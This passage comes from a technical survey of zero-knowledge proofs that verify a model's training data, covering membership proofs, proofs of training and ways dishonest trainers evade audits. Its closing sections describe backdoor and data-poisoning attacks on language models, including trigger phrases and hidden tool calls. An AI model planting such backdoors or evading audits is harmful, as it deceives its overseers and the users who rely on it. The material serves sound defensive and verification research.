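*g*ⱼ = sum over records of *s*ᵢ · *e*ᵢ · *x*ᵢⱼ,

where *s*ᵢ is 1 if record *i* is in the batch and 0 otherwise, *e*ᵢ is the model's error on that record, and *x*ᵢⱼ is its entry in column *j*. The trainer proves this sum with the sumcheck protocol. It also has to prove that each *e*ᵢ really is the prediction minus the true answer. Sharma found that the linear regression verifier wasn't checking this, and fixed it.

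The proofs hide the records, but the weights after every step are public. If a batch contained only one record, the change in the model's constant term would reveal *e*, and dividing the changes in the other weights by that change would reveal the whole record. The trainer therefore needs reasonably large batches. The zero-knowledge guarantee doesn't cover this leak, because the weight updates count as public.

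Logistic regression has another problem because the sigmoid function, which turns a score into a probability, isn't a polynomial. The protocol replaces it with 1/2 + *x*/4 − *x*³/48. Sharma gives an error of less than 0.03 for scores between −5 and 5, but at a score of 5 the formula gives −0.85, while the sigmoid gives 0.99. The error stays below 0.03 only for scores between about −1.8 and 1.8. Outside that range, the proof certifies a noticeably different training rule.

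Sharma tested the protocol on 2005 records of 30,000 credit card customers of a Taiwanese bank. Each record has 23 fields, such as age, credit limit and six months of bills and payments, and a label for whether the customer defaulted the next month. Each membership proof took about 20 kilobytes and 4.5 milliseconds regardless of the size of the bank's set, though the thesis elsewhere gives times between 3.7 and 7.9 milliseconds. The training proofs took at most about 80 kilobytes and 3 seconds per step, with no more than 256 training records.

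In another test, the bank's set and the training table had 4,096 records each, and between 5% and 100% of the training records came from the bank. The auditor identified every one correctly. Sharma points out that this was expected, since nobody in the test tried to forge a proof.

For all 30,000 customers, Sharma estimates six minutes per training step, or ten hours for 100 steps. The membership proofs would make up most of the package, taking 600 megabytes at 20 kilobytes per record. The proofs of the 100 training steps would take about 16 megabytes.

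### The gap between rows and columns

Nothing ensures that Sharma's row and column commitments are to the same table. The training proof uses the columns and the membership proof uses the rows, so a trainer with stolen records could commit to them by column, train on them, and publish row commitments to a harmless public dataset. Both proofs would pass, and the auditor would find no overlap with the bank's data. In the hospitals' version, the trainer could commit to approved records by row and poisoned ones by column.

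This defeats the protocol's main purpose, at least against a dishonest trainer. Sharma suggests closing the gap by comparing the two sets of commitments at a shared random entry of the table. The comparison has to involve all the table's entries at once, because the trainer might have changed only a few of the thousands, and checking one ordinary entry could miss the change.

Random weights can do this. Take two records with two fields each, (34, 5) and (47, 6). Give the records the weights 2 and 3, give the fields the weights 4 and 1, and multiply each entry by both of its weights. The total is the same in either direction:

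- **By row.** The first record gives 4·34 + 5 = 141 and the second 4·47 + 6 = 194. The total is 2·141 + 3·194 = 864.
- **By column.** The first field gives 2·34 + 3·47 = 209 and the second 2·5 + 3·6 = 28. The total is 4·209 + 28 = 864.

If the trainer changed the 47 to 48 in only one set of commitments, that total would become 876. The auditor must choose the weights at random after the trainer has published everything. Since KZG commitments are additive, the auditor can combine the row commitments without help, and the trainer then needs to open only the combined row and each column at one point. The gap looks fairly easy to close, but the details must be worked out and tested before anyone relies on the protocol.

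### Signing a dataset without proving the training

Proving every training step is expensive, so some researchers have tried to leave it out. Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, present a system for language models in which an authority, such as a hospital, signs a description of each dataset. The description contains the root of a tree over the records and labels such as "cancer" or "age 65+". A model provider fine-tunes a model on the dataset, which means that it continues training an existing model on new data, and commits to the change in the weights. With every answer to a user, it sends a proof of four facts:

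- The authority signed the description.
- The committed change equals the new weights minus the old ones.
- The provider correctly multiplied the change in each layer by a pseudorandom vector and added up the results.
- A hash ties the description, the user's question and the answer together.

The researchers fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model on medical questions. They report proving times of 0.84 seconds for 8 layers and 1.45 seconds for 32 layers, but their comparison with other systems lists 122 seconds.

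None of the four checks connects the weights to the records. Suppose the change in a layer is (3, −1, 2) and the pseudorandom vector is (5, 4, 1), so their dot product is 15 − 4 + 2 = 13. If the provider trained on something other than the signed dataset, the change might be (0, 7, −2), which gives 28 − 2 = 26. The auditor cannot know what the result should be, so 26 is as valid as 13. The checks also don't involve running the model, so the provider could write the answer by hand and hash that.

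The system by Namazi and colleagues shows that a provider has a signed description of a dataset and has committed to some weights. Their security theorem doesn't establish that the dataset influenced the model, although they say a valid proof implies this. Under their formal definition, a provider cheats only if it uses a description that the authority never signed. They suggest combining the system with proofs of training and of the model's answers, and their claim requires both. In ZkAudit, by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, the trainer first proves that the committed model came from the committed data. According to Allen and colleagues, only then does the trainer answer auditors' questions, which can include a copyright audit.

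### One changed pixel

All these methods compare records exactly. This is an advantage for an approved corpus, since a hospital that alters a diagnosis can no longer prove the record's membership, but it is a serious weakness for a forbidden set. If hospital B changes a laboratory value from 6.2 to 6.3, the record gets a new key, and the hospital can truthfully prove that this key isn't on the list. A trainer can likewise change a photograph's key by altering one pixel, or a text's key by adding a space. Honest processing, such as resizing an image, also changes the key.

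Sun and Zhang report 100% accuracy for their proofs, compared with 63.7% for the best statistical attack. But they took their positive examples directly from the training set, so the result applies only to exact copies. Sharma's test also used unaltered records.

Some changes are easy to undo before hashing, for instance by removing extra spaces. Longer texts can be compared piece by piece. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) searched 8.3 tebibytes of a language model's public training data for overlaps of at least 40 words and removed 156 candidate texts that were meant to be unseen. A trainer could do something similar in zero knowledge by proving that none of a text's 40-word passages is on a forbidden list. A 1,000-word text has 961 such passages, so it would need 961 proofs instead of one. Changing every fortieth word would still defeat the check.

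The natural way to compare images or paraphrases is by their embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network computes so that similar items get similar lists. A circuit can compute the squared distance between two lists and use a range proof to show that it exceeds a limit. With 100,000 training images, 1,000 forbidden ones and 768 numbers per list, that takes about 77 billion multiplications. The trainer would also have to prove that it ran the neural network correctly on every image, because otherwise it could make up the embeddings. Rounding the numbers and checking whether the results are equal takes much less computation but is less reliable. If the hospitals round laboratory values to whole numbers, 6.2 and 6.3 match, but 6.4 and 6.6 don't, even though they are close.

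*Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) examines the model instead of the data. The trainer runs its secret language model on a disputed text and averages the lowest log-probabilities that the model assigns to words in the text. A high average suggests that the text was in the training data. The proof reveals only whether the average exceeds a threshold. This method might catch a slightly altered copy, since it doesn't require an exact match.

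Membership inference is much weaker evidence, however. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) explains that measuring how often such a test wrongly identifies a text as training data requires knowing how the model would have behaved without that text, and retraining a large model to find out is too expensive. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) adds that these tests can't distinguish a record from its near-copies, and recommends outside evidence, such as signed lists of the training data, for claims about one exact record. A zero-knowledge proof guarantees that the trainer computed the score correctly, but it doesn't make the score stronger evidence that the text was in the training data.

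Statistical tests can also support a claim that a model wasn't trained on a particular dataset. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (2026) presents one that worked on every dataset and model tested. The test applies only to whole datasets, so it couldn't determine whether a model was trained on one patient's record.

Even an exact exclusion proof covers only the dataset the trainer committed to. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes how a model's owner, accused of training on a particular record, can produce a plausible training log for nearly the same model from data without that record. Such a log may raise reasonable doubt in court, but it doesn't prove that the original training run left the record out. An exclusion proof is more convincing if the trainer committed to its data before training.

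### Choosing selectively from good records

An approved corpus prevents hospital B from inventing patients, as long as the registry doesn't accept invented records. Trust in the registry's records depends on how it authenticates their sources. Even with a perfect registry, hospital B can still choose which records to use.

Suppose the registry contains 1,000 patients who took a certain drug, and 500 of them improved. If hospital B commits to the records of 300 who improved and 30 who didn't, the drug will appear to work for 91% of patients, even though every record is genuine and every membership proof is valid.

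Proofs about the distribution can catch this if someone thinks to check the right combination of fields. If hospital B chose 50 men who have a disease and 50 women who don't, a model trained on these records would learn that only men get it. Only a histogram of sex and disease together would expose the problem.

Taking the choice away from hospital B is safer. The registry could publish a separate root and record count for each hospital's list. If the count for hospital B is 5,000, and hospital B proves that it committed to 5,000 different records from its list, hospital B can't have left any out. If the hospitals want only a sample, a public random seed can pick the positions after the registry has published its root, and the circuit can check that the direction bits lead to those positions. Hospital B could still influence the selection by withholding some patients' records from the registry.

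## Linking the committed data to the trained model

The substitution problem is that a property proof covers only the committed records, so hospital B can still load a different table, perhaps with a few diagnoses changed, into the joint training.

The remedy depends on who runs the training. If the hospitals train jointly under MPC, hospital B has to load its records into the shared computation, and the others only need to check that those records match its commitment. If a hospital or an outside company trains alone, it has to prove that it trained the model correctly on the committed records, which takes far more computation.

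### Comparing the two copies

In HOLMES, Chang and colleagues have every party load its data twice, once into the MPC and once into the proof system. For the MPC, hospital B splits each number into random shares that add up to it. Counting modulo 101, the age 34 might become 80, 22 and 33, with one share for each hospital. For the proofs, hospital B makes a separate commitment to each number. In both forms, the hospitals can add hidden numbers together and multiply them by public ones without opening anything, and the consistency check uses little else:

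1. Hospital B picks a random number *r*, the mask, and loads it into both systems along with its data.
2. The hospitals toss a joint coin to get a random number *β*.
3. The MPC computes *ρ* = *r* + *x*₁*β* + *x*₂*β*² + ... + *x*ₙ*β*ⁿ, where *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are hospital B's numbers.
4. Hospital B proves to each of the other hospitals that its committed numbers give the same *ρ*.

For hospital B's first three ages, 34, 47 and 51, with *r* = 10 and *β* = 2, the result is 10 + 68 + 188 + 408 = 674. If hospital B committed to 47 but loaded 50 into the MPC, the MPC would compute 686, and the hospital couldn't prove that its committed numbers give 686.

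Two changes can cancel out. If hospital B loads 40 and 44 instead of 34 and 47, the result is still 674, because 2 · 40 + 4 · 44 = 2 · 34 + 4 · 47. But these changes cancel only for *β* = 2. For *β* = 3, the two sides are 516 and 525. To choose changes that cancel, hospital B would have to know *β* before loading its data, so the coin toss comes afterwards.

The same reasoning covers any number of changes. Write *d*ₖ for the difference between the two copies of the *k*-th number, and *d*₀ for any difference between the two masks. A false copy passes only if

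*d*₀ + *d*₁*β* + *d*₂*β*² + ... + *d*ₙ*β*ⁿ = 0.

The left side is a polynomial of degree at most *n*, so at most *n* values of *β* satisfy the equation. Chang and colleagues use a finite field with about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ elements. For a million records with four data fields each, *n* is four million, so a false copy passes less than once in a trillion attempts.

The mask keeps the data private by making every value of *ρ* equally likely, whatever the records contain. Without it, *ρ* would give the other hospitals an equation about the patients' records. Each check needs a new mask, because anyone could cancel out a reused one by subtracting the two results.

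On the bank data with 82,376 records, the check took less than a hundredth of a second. Getting the proof system and the MPC to use the same prime was harder. Chang and colleagues chose a proof system that works modulo 2⁶¹ − 1, which doesn't suit the fastest ways of preparing an MPC. They had to search for a prime that suits both and rewrite the proof system's arithmetic for it.

This check covers the commitments inside the proof system, which only the participating hospitals hold. If hospital B has also published a KZG commitment, the hospitals could link it to these commitments in a similar way. The MPC would evaluate the column's polynomial at a random point, add a mask, and compare the result with hospital B's opening at that point. A customer who took no part in the MPC would still have to trust that at least one hospital was honest, since all three together could fabricate the whole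 exchange.

### Limits on federated updates

In federated training, each hospital trains on its own records and sends a server only an update, the change in the model's weights. The server averages the updates and sends back a new model. The records never leave the hospital, even as shares, so the others have no copy to compare with the commitment.

Early proofs for this setting concern the update itself. In *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2023), Zhu, Wu and colleagues have each contributor prove that its hidden update is no longer than an agreed limit. The length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the weights. With two weights and a limit of 5, the update (3, 4) passes. If hospital B multiplies its update by 100 to outweigh the others, that update fails. To save work, the contributor proves the limit for a few random combinations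 of the changes instead of for the full set of changes, much as HOLMES replaces a large histogram with a sketch.

The update (−3, −4) also has length 5, though it pushes the model in exactly the wrong direction. Hospital B could compute its update from poisoned records, or invent it, and still pass the length check. The limit reduces the damage that one hospital can do in a round, but it doesn't connect the update to any dataset. To make that connection, hospital B needs a proof of training for its own part of the work, showing that it computed the update from its committed records with the agreed method.

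### One training step as a circuit

To produce a proof of training, the trainer expresses each training step as a circuit. For example, a model might have a single weight *w* and multiply a patient's laboratory value by *w* to predict whether the patient has a disease. The weight is 0.50, the laboratory value is 6.20, and the correct answer is 1 because the patient has the disease. Circuits need whole numbers, so the trainer writes everything in hundredths.

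1. **Inputs.** The circuit checks that the laboratory value, 620, and the answer, 100, come from a record in the committed dataset. It also checks that the weight, 50, opens the commitment to the current model.
2. **Prediction.** 50 · 620 = 31,000. Multiplying hundredths gives ten-thousandths, so the circuit divides by 100 and gets 310.
3. **Error.** 310 − 100 = 210.
4. **Gradient.** This number shows how strongly the weight affects the error. Here it is 210 · 620 / 100 = 1,302.
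5. **Update.** The trainer moves the weight by a small fraction of the gradient, say 0.01. That gives 13.02, which rounds to 13, so the new weight is 50 − 13 = 37, or 0.37.
6. **Output.** The circuit checks that 37 opens the commitment to the new model.

As in the proofs about means, the circuit only checks each division. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues use an equation that rounds to the nearest whole number. To show that *a*/*c* rounds to *b*, the trainer also supplies a remainder *s*, and the circuit checks that

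2*a* + *c* = 2*c* · *b* + *s*, with 0 ≤ *s* < 2*c*.

For the update above, this is 2,604 + 100 = 200 · 13 + 104.

Rounding matters because most updates are tiny. If an update is 0.6 hundredths and the circuit always rounds down to a whole hundredth, the weight does not change. When Waiwitlikhit and colleagues switched from rounding down to rounding to the nearest number, the accuracy of one small image model rose from 59.1% to 70.4%.

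To train a neural network, the trainer computes predictions from the first layer of weights to the last, then gradients from the last to the first. The backward pass consists largely of the same kinds of operations as the forward pass, so the circuits are similar. Non-linear functions are harder to express as circuits. The softmax, for example, turns a classifier's scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. If two exponentials are 0.5 and 1, written in thousandths as 500 and 1,000, dividing them by their sum, 1,500, and rounding gives 0 and 1 instead of one third and two thirds. The circuit has to multiply each exponential by 1,000 again before dividing, which gives 333 and 667.

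Each step's output commitment is the next step's input commitment, so the proofs form a chain from the starting weights to the finished model. If every step draws its records from the same dataset commitment as the property proofs, the trainer can't substitute other data. The chain does reveal the training method. As Balan and colleagues point out, the method is part of the public statement, although companies often treat it as a trade secret.

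### The first proofs of training

In 2023, Garg, Policharla and colleagues defined zero-knowledge proofs of training and built one for logistic regression. Their protocol builds on "MPC in the head", in which the prover simulates a multi-party computation (MPC) among imaginary parties and commits to everything each party would have seen. The verifier then picks some of the parties at random and checks their work. Since the prover doesn't know which parties the verifier will pick, it risks being caught if it cheats. Such proofs are usually as large as the computation, so the researchers used SNARK techniques to shrink them.

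The researchers tested the protocol on 262,144 records with 1,024 fields each, about 4 gigabytes of data. The prover needed about an hour for data checks, which it can reuse for other models, and about nine minutes for the training. The verifier needed less than half a minute, and the proof was smaller than 350 megabytes. Ordinary training on the same data took about one second, so proving took roughly 4,200 times as long, excluding a preparatory phase that the researchers didn't time.

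Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) moved on to neural networks in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*. Their system, Kaizen, handles a 10-million-weight version of the image classifier VGG-11. Each new proof also confirms that the previous one was valid, so the auditor only needs to check the last. That proof is 1.36 megabytes and takes about a tenth of a second to check, however many steps the training had.

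However, Kaizen's prover is slow. The February 2024 preprint reports 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images, and later work cites about 15 minutes. A single pass over 50,000 images has 3,125 steps, which would take about 48 days to prove at 22 minutes per step, or 33 days at 15. According to Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, Kaizen also leaves out the softmax, which most image classifiers use.

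In ZkAudit, the trainer links the committed data to the model by proving each training step on that data, in a publicly drawn random order. The trainer publishes these proofs with a commitment to the final weights. An auditor can then ask the trainer to compute any function of the data and weights. If the trainer agrees, it computes the result and proves that it used the committed data and weights.

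For a version of the image classifier MobileNet, proving one training step on one image took between 48 and 328 seconds, depending on the precision of the numbers. At the highest precision, proving one pass over a set of 1,020 flower photographs would take about 93 hours on one machine, although the trainer can divide the steps among several machines. On a set of skin photographs, the model's accuracy at recognising diseases was slightly lower than with ordinary training, at 38.5% compared with 39.0%.

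| Audit | What the trainer proves | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Censorship | How a recommender system ranks an item compared with a random sample of others, to within 5% or 1% | $0.42 or $10.59 |
| Copyright | No training image is too similar to the copyright owner's image | $108 |
| Demographics | Summary statistics about the groups in the training data | $108 |
| Counterfactual | How recommendations change if the trainer repeats the training with altered inputs | $8,456 |

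The copyright audit compares features that a neural network extracts from the images, so it could catch a photograph with one altered pixel, which an exact membership check would miss. The counterfactual audit is expensive because the trainer has to prove two training runs. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compare its cost with that of the average financial audit of a large American company, about $13 million. But their recommender system was trained on only 900,188 film ratings, so the comparison is weak evidence about commercial systems. They also estimated the cost of proving full training runs without producing all the proofs.

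### Choosing a convenient seed

A trainer that proves every step may still be free to choose the random seed, which determines details such as the starting weights and the order of the records. In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (2025), Tan, Gascón and colleagues show how a dishonest trainer can exploit this. It trains the model many times with different seeds, keeps the version that gives the answer it wants for a particular person, and produces a valid proof of that run.

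The researchers trained 1,000 logistic regression models on each of five datasets, changing only the seed. They counted the people for whom at least one seed reversed a confident prediction, meaning one with a probability below 45% or above 55%. The share ranged from 1.5% on a heart disease dataset to 13.5% on a dataset of chess games.

An auditor could choose the seed, but then the trainer would have to repeat the training for every auditor. A public random source like ZkAudit's solves this problem if it determines all the random choices, though the trainer then depends on an outside service.

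Tan and colleagues prove that the model is close to the best possible one for the committed data. They don't need seeds, because they don't prove how the trainer arrived at the model. This works for models with a convex loss function. The loss measures the model's total error, and a convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so a trainer who keeps reducing it ends up near the minimum.

Nobody needs to know exactly where the bottom is. Trainers commonly add a penalty for large weights, (*λ*/2)‖*w*‖², where ‖*w*‖ is the length of the list of weights. With this penalty, the bowl has a single lowest point *w*\*, and the slope increases by at least *λ* for every unit of distance from it. The slope at the trainer's model *w* therefore limits how far away the bottom can be:

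‖*w* − *w*\*‖ ≤ ‖∇*L*(*w*)‖ / *λ*.

Here ∇*L*(*w*) is the gradient of the loss over the whole dataset. If *λ* is 0.5 and the gradient has length 0.004, the model is at most 0.008 from the best one. The circuit only has to compute this one gradient, however many passes over the data the training took. It rounds every intermediate result both up and down and keeps both, so rounding errors can make the proven distance too large but never too small.

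In tests with 1,000 randomly chosen models within 0.01 of the optimum, none reversed a confident prediction. At a distance of 0.1, up to 3.1% of confident predictions changed. The models that the researchers proved were all less than 0.009 from the optimum.

The proofs took 13 minutes for 30,162 records with 44 fields, and 4.9 hours for 246,013 records with 121 fields. Tan and colleagues estimate that the protocol by Garg and colleagues would need about 145 hours, or 30 times as long, for a dataset like the larger one, assuming 1,000 passes over the data. Judging by the published times, the older protocol would probably be faster for fewer than about 27 passes, though the two systems differ too much for an exact comparison.

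This approach solves the substitution problem well. If the trainer secretly used other records, its model would normally end up near a different optimum and fail the proof. If the model passed anyway, the swap would have changed it very little. But the loss of an ordinary deep neural network isn't convex, so the method doesn't work for most image and language models.

### Checking a finished set of decision trees

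For tables like those of the three hospitals, decision trees often predict better than neural networks. XGBoost, a widely used method, builds a series of small trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. A tree sends each record down a path determined by questions such as "is the patient older than 60?" and assigns a score at the end.

Repeating this training inside a circuit would take an enormous amount of work, because the trainer would have to keep sorting records into hidden groups. *ZKBoost* instead checks the finished trees, which the trainer already has. The circuit sends every record through each tree to find where it ends up, then adds up the records' errors from the ends of the paths back to the first question. It uses these totals to check that every question was the best available choice and that every final score is correct. Checking finished trees also lets the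 trainer prove different trees at the same time.

With 100 trees on a fast local network, the proof took 19 minutes for 569 breast cancer records and 22 minutes for 30,001 credit card records, so the number of records seems to have little effect on the proving time at this scale. The prover and the verifier exchanged 52 gigabytes of data for the first dataset and 61 gigabytes for the second. Because the proof is interactive, the prover would have to repeat this exchange with every new auditor. Rounding everything to whole numbers changed the accuracy by at most one percentage point.

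The paper also describes a weakness in some earlier proofs for machine learning. Suppose a circuit works modulo 101 and verifies that 7 divided by 2 is 3 with remainder 1 by checking that 2 · 3 + 1 = 7. A dishonest trainer could instead claim that the answer is 54 with remainder 0, because 2 · 54 = 108, which wraps around to 7. The remainder passes its range check, so the circuit also has to check that the answer is no larger than 50. With a similar trick, a trainer could make a bad question in a decision tree look like the best one. *ZKBoost* adds range checks throughout to prevent this. An auditor who accepts a proof of training should therefore ask how the circuit handles overflow, since a faulty circuit can accept false results even when the proof system is sound.

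### Proofs for private updates and language models

*VeriDP* (Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) links each update in federated training to committed data, which limits on updates alone do not do. Each hospital commits to its dataset and proves, for every training step, that it used records from that dataset. The server checks the proof before it adds the hospital's update to the model.

*VeriDP* proves a form of training with differential privacy, in which the hospital shortens any record's gradient that exceeds an agreed maximum length and adds random noise to the average. If the maximum is 5, for example, a gradient of (6, 8), which has length 10, becomes (3, 4). The circuit checks the shortening, the noise and the update. No single party controls the seed for the noise.

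Abdolmaleki and colleagues prove every step separately because a hospital could otherwise leave out the noise in early rounds and make up for it later. As in Kaizen, the proofs are combined into one. The combined proof is 3 to 4 kilobytes long and takes 2 to 5 milliseconds to check.

The prover again does most of the computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists proving times of 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per record on one processor core, for models with up to 11.2 million weights. At those rates, a single pass over 100,000 records would take between nine hours and ten days on one core. The hospital must also use the same dataset commitment for this proof as for its property proofs, or the substitution problem returns.

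Language models are much larger, so researchers have started with fine-tuning. A popular method, LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only a small set of additional ones. VeriLoRA proves one LoRA training step for models with 3 to 13 billion weights in about two to four minutes on a powerful graphics processor. According to Xia and colleagues, proving a step takes about a thousand times as long as running it. At four minutes each, proving 1,000 steps would take almost three days.

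*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four such processors. Its proof also connects each step to an approved list of data sources and fails if the trainer swaps in a record from elsewhere or skips an update. Proofs of a model's test score, such as the one by Liang and colleagues, avoid the computation needed to prove each step but don't identify the training data.

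### Sampling a frontier training run

Training one of the largest language models from scratch takes far more computation than fine-tuning. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) cites an estimate by Baker and colleagues that zero-knowledge proofs would add an overhead of about 500,000 times. At that rate, the proof for a $100 million training run would cost about $50 trillion.

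Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that the trainer can avoid nearly all of this cost if the auditor checks only random samples. In their design, the trainer publishes Merkle roots of its dataset, its starting weights and a secret description of the training procedure before it begins. The rest works as follows:

1. The auditor picks random records from the committed dataset. The trainer performs one training step on them and proves that it followed the committed procedure.
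2. During training, the trainer publishes Merkle roots of six intermediate results for every layer at every step.
3. A device that the auditor controls records hashes of the data that pass between the trainer's computers. Without this outside evidence, the trainer could publish consistent commitments for a training run that never happened.
4. The auditor picks a step and some entries of an intermediate result. The trainer repeats that part of the computation and proves that the entries are correct and match the published roots.

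The proofs cover the floating-point arithmetic that graphics processors perform, including its rounding. Most earlier systems use integer arithmetic instead, so the trainer has to change its training or prove a slightly different computation.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the design would add an overhead of 2% to 10% when training a model with 405 billion weights. Most of this comes from making the processors give exactly the same result each time, so that the trainer can repeat a step later. Ordinary training isn't exactly repeatable because the processors may add numbers in a different order and round differently. The researchers estimate that making it repeatable adds 1.6% to 8.2%, based on a model with 7 billion weights on eight processors. The trainer also has to store old versions of the weights, which would take up 81 terabytes for 100 steps.

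The two estimates differ so much partly because they are for different guarantees. The estimate of 5 × 10⁵ is for proofs of the full computation, while the new design can miss small deviations. If at least 1% of the entries in an intermediate result are wrong, an auditor who checks 4,605 of them will almost certainly notice. But if only one entry in 10,000 is wrong, the auditor will find no errors about 63% of the time.

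Choosing which training steps to check is a bigger problem for training data, as it was for Berghoff's random checks. If the trainer uses unapproved records in ten of a million steps, an auditor who checks 1,000 steps at random has only about a 1% chance of noticing.

Nobody has built the system yet. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a working prototype would take about three years, and they list thirteen open problems. One is to connect the recorded network traffic to the numbers in the training computation. The riskiest is to prove the backward pass for a model with at least a million weights, which they say nobody has done. They presumably mean with the processors' own arithmetic, since Kaizen proves it for 10 million weights in a finite field. The design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or models that use only some of their weights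 for each word, as many of the largest current models do. The overhead of 2% to 10% is therefore a reasonable research target, but too uncertain to base a regulation on.

A statistical check would take even less computation. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes one called Proof-of-Training-Data. The trainer gives the auditor its data, its settings and copies of the model from different stages of training. A model usually fits records better shortly after training on them, so the auditor can test whether each copy fits the records that the trainer claims to have just used. The method caught many kinds of false reports in the paper's experiments, but it gives no cryptographic guarantee and could easily miss a few extra records. The auditor also has to see the data, so hospitals A and C couldn't use this method to check hospital B.

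## What the proofs establish about data quality

A chain of proofs can connect hospital B's published commitment to the finished model. Even a complete chain doesn't establish whether the committed records are any good, because every proof is about the entries in the table, and hospital B decides what to enter.

### Why invented patients pass

Suppose hospital B replaces its eight records with eight invented patients. It keeps the original ages and fills in plausible sexes, laboratory values and diagnoses. Every statistic about age is unchanged, every entry is in range, and no record repeats. Hospital B can prove all of this, and every statement it proves is true of the table it committed to.

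A better proof system would not help, for three reasons:

1. The real table and the invented one both have the tested property, so hospital B can make a valid proof for either.
2. The commitment is hiding, so the published value doesn't reveal which table is behind it.
3. The proof is zero-knowledge, so it reveals only that the property holds, and it holds for both tables.

An auditor will therefore accept the invented table as often as the real one, apart from a negligible difference, whatever rule they use. If they could tell the two tables apart using the proof, the proof would reveal something about the secret records and so would not be zero-knowledge.

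Adding tests reduces the number of tables that pass, but that number starts out very large. Even if the tests fixed all eight ages, each patient could still have any of 2 × 1,000 × 500 = 1,000,000 combinations of sex, laboratory value and diagnosis, which makes 10⁴⁸ possible tables. If the tests fixed the exact contents of every column, and the eight diagnoses were all different, hospital B could still assign the diagnoses to its patients in 40,320 ways.

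A test of whether laboratory values fit the diagnoses would catch carelessly invented patients, but hospital B could pass it by generating patients from a statistical model of real ones. The auditor must also choose the tests without knowing who hospital B's patients are, so the tests have to accept any plausible set of patients.

The argument doesn't apply when a check uses information that hospital B doesn't control, such as another organisation's signature or data from another hospital's patients. The most useful remedies add such information.

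### How many poisoned records get through

A hospital can plant a backdoor while leaving most of its records unchanged. A test that still accepts a dataset with *m* altered records also accepts it with *m* poisoned ones. The tests by Chang and colleagues rejected a dataset only after 5% to 13% of its values had changed, or 1,000 to 2,600 values in a dataset of 20,000.

Attackers may need far fewer poisoned documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. This was meant to teach the models to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even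 though the largest models were trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

When the researchers fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data.

*SilentCall* (2026) confirms that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, but its attack needed more examples. The attack plants hidden tool calls (requests to outside software) in a model with 4 billion weights. In 161 training runs, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and it became common from about 1,000. By contrast, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) used at most 50. The larger of its two models needed fewer poisoned examples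 than the smaller, though the paper repeated the training with different random seeds only for the lower numbers of poisoned examples.

Some backdoors are harder to plant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) trained a model with 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.01% or 0.0005% were poisoned. After several further stages of training, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts. If the lower rate is a share of tokens, it amounts to about 500,000 poisoned tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that Souly and colleagues used. Their gibberish attack was probably easier because it is simple and they measured it right after the first stage of training. But each test at these low rates used only one training run.

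The number of poisoned records needed therefore varies by attack, but even 1,000 would be only 1% of the records at a hospital with 100,000. Most of these experiments used text, so they give only a rough idea of how many false rows would corrupt a model trained on patient tables.

Stricter tests can't close this gap, because honest datasets vary by chance. If 10% of the population has a certain diagnosis, a hospital with 100,000 patients should have about 10,000 such patients. A test that accepts 95% of honest hospitals has to allow counts up to about 190 above or below that. For a hospital with a million patients, the margin is almost 600. A larger dataset lets an attacker insert more poisoned records without failing the test, while the number that an attack needs seems to grow very little.

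### Poison that takes effect in the pooled data

The hospitals might train a small model on each hospital's data and check how it behaves, instead of relying on statistics. This can miss an attack that works only on the combined data.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, demonstrate such an attack on a classifier of handwritten digits. They put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The training data also included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The resulting model mistook only 9.8% of patched test images of those four digits for a 7. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, the rate rose to 60.5%. Test images without a patch almost never triggered the error.

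The effect can be even stronger in language models. Clarke and colleagues told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They trained a second copy of the model on these lists, which contained no German words, and it still answered in English. After they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael.

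A small regression can explain this. Let *a* be the model's estimate of the task's effect and *b* its estimate of the trigger's effect. The task and trigger always occur together in the poisoned examples, so fitting those examples requires only that *a* + *b* = 1, and training tends to assign most of the effect to the task. The clean examples have the same task without the trigger or the unwanted behaviour, so fitting them requires *a* = 0. Then *b* = 1, and the trigger alone now produces the behaviour.

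This means hospital B's X-rays could look harmless in a trial run on their own but become dangerous once combined with honest X-rays from A and C. Any trial training should therefore use the pooled data, which requires MPC. Even then, the trial would reveal the backdoor only if someone tested the model with the right trigger.

### Datasets selected to look fair

A dishonest organisation can also mislead an auditor with genuine records. *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) presents a method that a decision-maker could use to choose which records to publish as evidence of fairness, so that the decisions look fair and the selection is hard to detect.

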